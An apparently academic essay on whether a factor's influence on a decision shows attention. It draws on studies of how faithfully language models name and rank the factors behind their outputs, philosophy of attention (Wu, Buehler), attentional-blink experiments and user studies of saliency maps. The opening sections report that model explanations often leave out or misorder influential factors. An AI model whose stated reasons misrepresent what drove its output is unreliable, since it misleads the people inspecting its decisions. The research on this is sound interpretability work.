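With three factors and no ties, a rank correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped, and negative for the other three orders. Random orders average 0. The stated orders therefore contained some information, but not enough to rely on the order in a single explanation. The models also varied widely. On prompts, the correlation with necessity was 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

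However, the models had to consider both whether changing a factor would alter the outcome (necessity) and whether the factor alone would determine it (sufficiency), then give a single ranking. For the adviser task, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named factors correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so no single ranking could have matched both well.

The figures for unnamed factors should also be read with some care. In a client profile, the model names three factors and leaves 15 unnamed, and the researchers compared the strongest of those 15 with the weakest of the three. In a prompt with four risky passages, the model leaves only one unnamed if it names three that are present, which partly explains the lower figures in that task. Since each score comes from three runs, the highest of 15 will tend to be too high by chance.

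In the adviser task, the first, second and third factors the models named had average necessity scores of 0.731, 0.583 and 0.482, while the strongest unnamed factor averaged 0.698. The first factor named was therefore usually important, but the models often left out a factor that mattered more than the second or third. As a group, the three named factors were about as necessary as the three strongest unnamed ones (0.584 and 0.561).

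The models did much better at showing which factors mattered across all the clients. How often they named a factor correlated with its average necessity (0.903) and average sufficiency (0.808). For prompts, the correlations were 0.690 and 0.500. The models named attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards most often, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the risk score. Pawar and colleagues call this difference between mention and influence a "salience gap". Someone who read hundreds of these explanations could learn roughly what drives a model's choice of adviser, even though any one explanation might be wrong about its client.

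More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the adviser task, the share of explanations that left out a more sufficient factor fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at low, medium and high effort. In the prompt task, it fell from 25% to 3%. But the order of the named factors did not improve steadily. In the adviser task, the correlation between that order and necessity rose from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort and then fell to 0.353 at high effort.

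In the adviser task, Opus 4.6 left out a more necessary factor less often than Sonnet 5 did (51% of cases compared with 64%), but Sonnet 5 was much better at ordering the factors it named. Which ability matters more depends on the reader. A refused applicant who can fix only one problem needs the right order. An inspector looking for a forbidden factor, such as the postcode, needs a complete list, because a list limited to three factors can leave it out even if all three were influential.

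## Does influence on the output show what was attended to?

A lender may leave the postcode out of her stated reasons, but an inspector can test whether it influenced her by changing it on some of her forms and seeing whether her decisions change. The result doesn't establish whether she attended to the postcode or ignored it, and researchers disagree about how much it shows about her attention. Some treat influence as part of what attention is, some keep the two separate, and others use influence as a rough sign of attention.

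### Three views

In 1987, the psychologists Alan Allport and Odmar Neumann independently proposed that attention is *selection for action*. The philosopher Wayne Wu, the proposal's main defender today, has argued that attending to something and selecting it for action are the same. Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* argues only for the weaker claim that if a person selects something to guide a response, that person is attending to it. Responses include mental ones, such as memorising a number or drawing a conclusion.

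Wu's main argument is based on how psychologists run experiments. They can't observe attention directly, so they set tasks that people can do only by selecting a particular target. For example, people hear a different voice in each ear and repeat what one of them says. If they repeat it correctly, researchers infer that they attended to that voice. Researchers have also used such tasks to find visual attention in bees. Wu also cites the usual textbook definition of attention as selection for further processing. Producing a response is a kind of further processing, so selecting something to respond to it should count as attention.

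Buehler (2022), in *Seeing Circles*, objects that researchers can choose tasks that clearly involve attention without believing that every response involves it. A biologist can study running by filming sprinters without believing that all movement is running. This is a good objection to the argument from experiments, but not to the argument from the textbook definition.

The economists' m is a measurable counterpart to Wu's view because it defines a shopper's attention to a tax by how strongly the tax affects her purchases. If "attention" means m, influence shows attention by definition.

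Cranford and colleagues distinguish attention from influence. They warn that "salience", their word for influence, might wrongly suggest attention, since a person can attend to one feature more than the others without that feature contributing to the decision. The best argument for using separate terms is that researchers need them to discover and report cases where the two differ. In Fisher's food experiment, people looked at liked and disliked foods for about the same time per fixation but gave the disliked ones much more weight.

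On the proxy view, attention and influence are different, but influence can be evidence of attention. This view is appealing in practice because an inspector usually has records of a lender's decisions but hardly ever of her eye movements. Gabaix gives it some support by noting that the time people spend looking can predict simple choices between two or three options very well, but the inspector needs the reverse inference, from choices to attention.

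Vision scientists are unlikely to settle this question soon by defining attention better. Ruth Rosenholtz, in the symposium *Attention*, argues that some methods for studying attention may have measured the limits of peripheral vision instead, and describes banning the word from her laboratory for a year. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025) replies that the loose concept has worked well and that insisting on one definition can lead researchers astray. It seems better to test the inference from influence to attention in particular cases than to wait for an agreed definition.

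### Attention without influence

People often check something and find no reason to act. Gabaix cites evidence that a typical investor reviews her portfolio 12 times a year but changes it only twice. Someone with only her trading records would miss about ten reviews a year that led to no change.

What she saw on those ten occasions could still have influenced her, because she would presumably have sold some shares if they had collapsed. The same is true of a lender who checks that every form has a signature. If all 100 forms are signed, the lender's decisions don't show that signatures matter to her, but she would refuse an unsigned form. In both cases a wider comparison would reveal the influence, so they refute only a local version of the proxy, the claim that a feature received no attention if it had no influence in one comparison or one batch of records.

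A wider comparison doesn't reveal attention to a fact that someone considers and rejects as irrelevant. Suppose an applicant has a parking fine. The lender spends a minute wondering whether it matters and decides that parking fines have nothing to do with repaying a loan. Removing the fine wouldn't change her decision, and neither would adding ten more. By the economists' measure, m is zero for the fine, even though she attended to it.

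Wu could reply that the lender did select the fine for an action, the mental act of considering whether it mattered. This is a fair defence of Wu's view, but it doesn't help the inspector, who sees only approvals and refusals. A defender of the proxy could suggest measuring a different output, such as how long the lender took. An extra minute on forms with parking fines would be good evidence that she considered the fines, but it would be evidence about the process, and the original claim was that influence on the decision is enough.

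In an even simpler case from Buehler, a footballer is walking up to take a penalty when the referee's whistle distracts him for a split second, before he thinks about the penalty again. The whistle got his attention, but he did nothing about it. According to Buehler, Wu has answered such cases by counting very slight responses, such as becoming conscious of the sound or storing it in memory. Buehler thinks this would count too many things as attended to, since many things that people perceive without attending to them also leave slight traces.

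Redundant information causes a different problem. Suppose an applicant's file contains two credit reports that record the same default. The lender reads the first report carefully, refuses the loan and never opens the second. If the first had been missing, she would have read the second and refused anyway. Each report therefore has a removal effect of 0 and a Shapley value of ½, like the house and the guarantor under the OR rule, and neither measure shows that she read only the first.

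No measure based only on inputs and outputs can tell these two reports apart, because her decision depends on them in exactly the same way. The second report counts as influential because of what she would have done in a situation that didn't arise. Removing both would show that at least one mattered, but someone would have to watch her to learn which one she read.

### Influence without attention

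Buehler argues that cognitive science has also found the reverse case, in which information guides a response without attention. The main example is a 2009 experiment by Joo and colleagues that used an effect called the *attentional blink*. When people watch a stream of about ten items a second and have to report two targets, they often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. The usual explanation is that the first target is still taking up their attention.

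The first target in this experiment was a digit among letters, and the second was a display of circles. People judged whether the circles on the left or the right were larger on average. They were correct 69.0% of the time when they also had to identify the digit and 68.9% when they only had to judge the circles. The delay between the two targets made no difference. Guessing would have given 50%, so the circles influenced people's answers, apparently while the digit occupied their attention. Buehler adds that studies using several other methods suggest that people can pick up the overall properties of a scene in this way.

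Wu replies that only *focused* attention, the kind directed at a single object, was occupied. Joo and colleagues themselves wrote that people do best at this task when they distribute their attention over the display. The blink returned in a control experiment where people had to attend to a localised target.

Buehler also appeals to brain recordings. When a person's attention selects an item on one side of a screen, electrodes at the back of the head usually pick up a signal called the N2pc. Several studies found that this signal weakened or vanished for the second target during the blink. But Wu points out that researchers calculate the N2pc from the difference between recordings from the two sides of the head, so it can't appear when everything is in the centre of the screen, as it is in the standard experiment. If a missing N2pc meant a lack of attention, people in those experiments would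 never attend to anything.

Wu seems right about this. Buehler acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody has made these recordings with the circles. Even such recordings might not settle the question, because people had to compare the two sides of the display, and attending equally to both might leave no difference to record.

The experiment with the circles is good evidence that information can influence a judgement without focused attention. It is weaker evidence that information can do so without any attention, because people were trying to judge the circles. If the postcode influenced the lender's decision, the experiment is therefore a reason to doubt an inspector who concludes that she concentrated on it, but not one who concludes only that she took it in.

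Philosophers have offered everyday counterexamples to Wu as well. People switch on the light in a familiar room without thinking about the switch, and adjust their steps to the height of a stair without noticing. Wu answers that attention can be automatic and go unnoticed. People make one to three eye movements a second, or roughly 61,000 to 184,000 a day by Wu's calculation, and are unaware of most of them. Not noticing that you attended to something is therefore poor evidence that you didn't.

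If the only sign of automatic attention is that the information guided the action, no experiment could find influence without attention. Experiments therefore couldn't refute Wu's claim, but the claim would be of little use to the inspector. Hearing that the lender had "automatically attended" to the postcode would tell him only that it had guided her decision.

Psychologists can also influence people with things those people can't report. A *masked prime* is a word or shape shown very briefly before another pattern covers it. People usually can't say what it was, but it can still speed up or slow down their response to the next thing they see. This is influence without awareness, but Wu's account allows people to select information without being conscious of it. To show influence without attention, an experimenter would also have to draw people's attention away from the prime, because someone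 waiting for the next item on a screen is already attending to the screen.

Defaults are a clearer case. In Gabaix's formula, people move only a fraction m of the way from a default value to the true one. Suppose a lender assumes that applicants have debts of 5,000, and m is 0.2. If an applicant's true debt is 10,000, the lender acts as if it were:

0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 5,000 = 6,000

Raising the true debt on the form by 1,000 raises this figure by 200, while raising the default by 1,000 raises it by 800. The default therefore has four times as much influence as the true debt, although it came to mind without any thinking. It may also be only a rough average, as when a shopper's default is $10 for a product with an average price of $10.85.

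The lender example refutes the broader claim that people attend most to whatever influences them most. It doesn't count against m as a measure of attention to the form, since m is low and the lender did pay little attention to the debt line. A defender of Wu could say that the lender automatically selects the default from memory, in which case the argument about the light switch would apply here too.

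Some influences don't depend on the person selecting any information. For example, a hot office might make the lender stricter even if she never thinks about the temperature. This is consistent with Wu's view, because she doesn't use the temperature to guide her response, but it shows that attention can't be inferred from influence alone. Her decisions could look exactly the same if she read a thermometer every morning and deliberately refused more loans on hot days.

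Position might have influenced the shoppers who favoured the right-most stockings whether or not they attended to it. They denied its influence, so we know that they did not give it as a reason, but not whether they attended to it. The students who named Tide after memorising "ocean" and "moon" must have attended to those words while memorising them, but perhaps not while choosing a detergent.

### When the inference is sound

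Influence can still be good evidence of attention if the inspector designs his test with these cases in mind. He needs the input to vary, preferably because he set it at random, or he will miss inputs like the signature that was present on every form. He also needs to make sure no substitute is present, or test the substitutes together, as with the two credit reports.

An investigator should know how the input reaches the decision. A lender might refuse more people from one district because she reads their postcodes, or because a clerk sorts the forms by district and she is tired when she reaches the last pile. If the investigator changes the postcodes after the clerk has sorted the forms, the sorting can't explain any resulting change in her decisions. The investigator also needs evidence about the decision process that agrees with the evidence about influence. Tracking where the lender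 looks can provide this, though imperfectly.

One way to meet all these conditions is to use a computer form that keeps each entry covered until the lender moves the mouse over it. Suppose the inspector assigns each applicant a postcode from a rich or a poor district at random, removes anything else that would reveal the district, and gets these approval rates:

| | Rich district | Poor district |
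|---|---|---|
| Lender uncovered the postcode (half of the forms) | 70% | 50% |
| Lender left it covered (the other half) | 60% | 60% |
| All forms | 65% | 55% |

The last row shows that the postcode influenced her decisions, and the first two show that it did so only when she uncovered it. She decided whether to uncover each postcode before she knew what it was, so the difference in the first row can't be due to her choosing to uncover particular districts. With enough forms to rule out chance, this would be strong evidence that she took in the postcode and used it. If the postcode had made a difference on the covered forms too, the inspector would have to look for another way it could have affected her decisions.

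The test can provide evidence that she attended to something, but not that she ignored it. If she had uncovered the postcode and approved 60% of both groups, the postcode would have had no measured influence, but she might still have read it and thought about it, as she did with the parking fine.

For a neural network, it is easy to vary the input and test substitutes, but less clear what should count as process evidence. Attention weights are an obvious candidate, but in the driving model they did not pick out a car whose removal changed the plan. An engineer could instead trace how information about the car moved through the network. This would show how the network used that information, and calling the use "attention" would not explain anything further.

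### Calling influence "attention"

Writers on neural networks often describe influence as attention without any such check. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, asks what a network "pays attention to" when it recognises animals, and answers that it is the pixels with large gradients for the "cat" score. Hanada reasons that networks may treat some inputs as more important even without a built-in attention mechanism. That is a claim about influence, and "depends on" would express it just as well.

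The phrase "pays attention to" suggests more than a gradient can show. The pixels of a cat's ear could have gradients near zero for the same reason that an income above the lender's ceiling does, and a reader of the map could conclude that the network ignored the ear. Hanada also plots the size of each gradient without its sign, so a pixel that would lower the "cat" score if brightened looks the same as one that would raise it.

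Somers and colleagues used the same phrase about pixel maps in 2019. In 2020, three of those four researchers were on Cranford's team, which warned against reading "salience" as attention, though their definition of the term had not changed.

### What readers make of the displays

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, tested how people interpret influence maps. They used 89 photographs that a network had classified, 59 of them wrongly. Participants saw each photograph with two possible labels and guessed which one the network had chosen. One group of 41 saw the photographs without maps, and another of 46 also saw maps of the regions that had most influenced the network.

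Without the maps, people expected the network to be right 73% of the time, although it was right on only 34% of the photographs. They seem to have assumed that it would identify the photographs as they did. The maps improved their guesses by about 14 percentage points on photographs the network got wrong, but worsened them by about 3 points on those it got right. On 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with a map than without one.

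Yang and colleagues think that people compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves. In their model, the probability that a viewer assigns to each label is proportional to:

probability without the map × e^(λ × similarity)

Similarity measures how closely the map matches the regions that people would mark for that label, and λ controls how much the match matters. Suppose that before seeing the map, someone is 80% sure the network chose "toaster" over "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.2 to what people would draw for "toaster" and 0.8 for "quill". If λ is 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by e³, or about 20, which raises the probability of "quill" from 20% to 83%. The model's accuracy on each photograph had a correlation of 0.86 with the participants' accuracy, so the model captures a good deal of how people read these maps.

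To find out what people would draw, the researchers asked other participants to mark regions of the same photographs. For the label that didn't fit the photograph, they told participants to mark the regions "you believe the robot attended to". The maps showed influence, so the researchers had made the same substitution as Hanada. Their results fit the idea that people read an influence map as if it showed where someone like them would look. But they only asked participants to guess the label, so they did not test whether anyone believed that the network had attended to the bright regions or ignored the dark ones. A follow-up experiment could show everyone the same maps, described as "influence" to some people and "attention" to others, and ask which parts of the picture the network had ignored.

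People also have trouble with scores for tables of data. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict which of two labels a program would give to items such as wines, each described by five features. Some participants saw *importance* scores, which show how strongly a feature supported the program's prediction. Others saw *attributions*, which also show whether the feature counted for or against it. The researchers then fitted models of several reasoning strategies to each person's answers.

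People given importance scores reasoned in very different ways. Depending on the dataset, the best-fitting strategy in 22% to 35% of sessions ignored the scores and relied on a few features that had seemed useful during training. In another 18% to 37%, people seem to have used the scores to direct their attention, concentrating on the highest-scoring features and recalling earlier cases with similar values. In 3% to 7%, they mistook the scores for the features' values, reading a long bar beside "alcohol" to mean a strong wine. The most common strategy, at 37% to 39%, was to guess from experience which way each feature counted and add up the scores.

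When shown attributions, people no longer had to guess the direction, and the models classified everyone who wasn't answering at random as adding up the scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension test, so ordinary readers may find both displays harder than these participants did.
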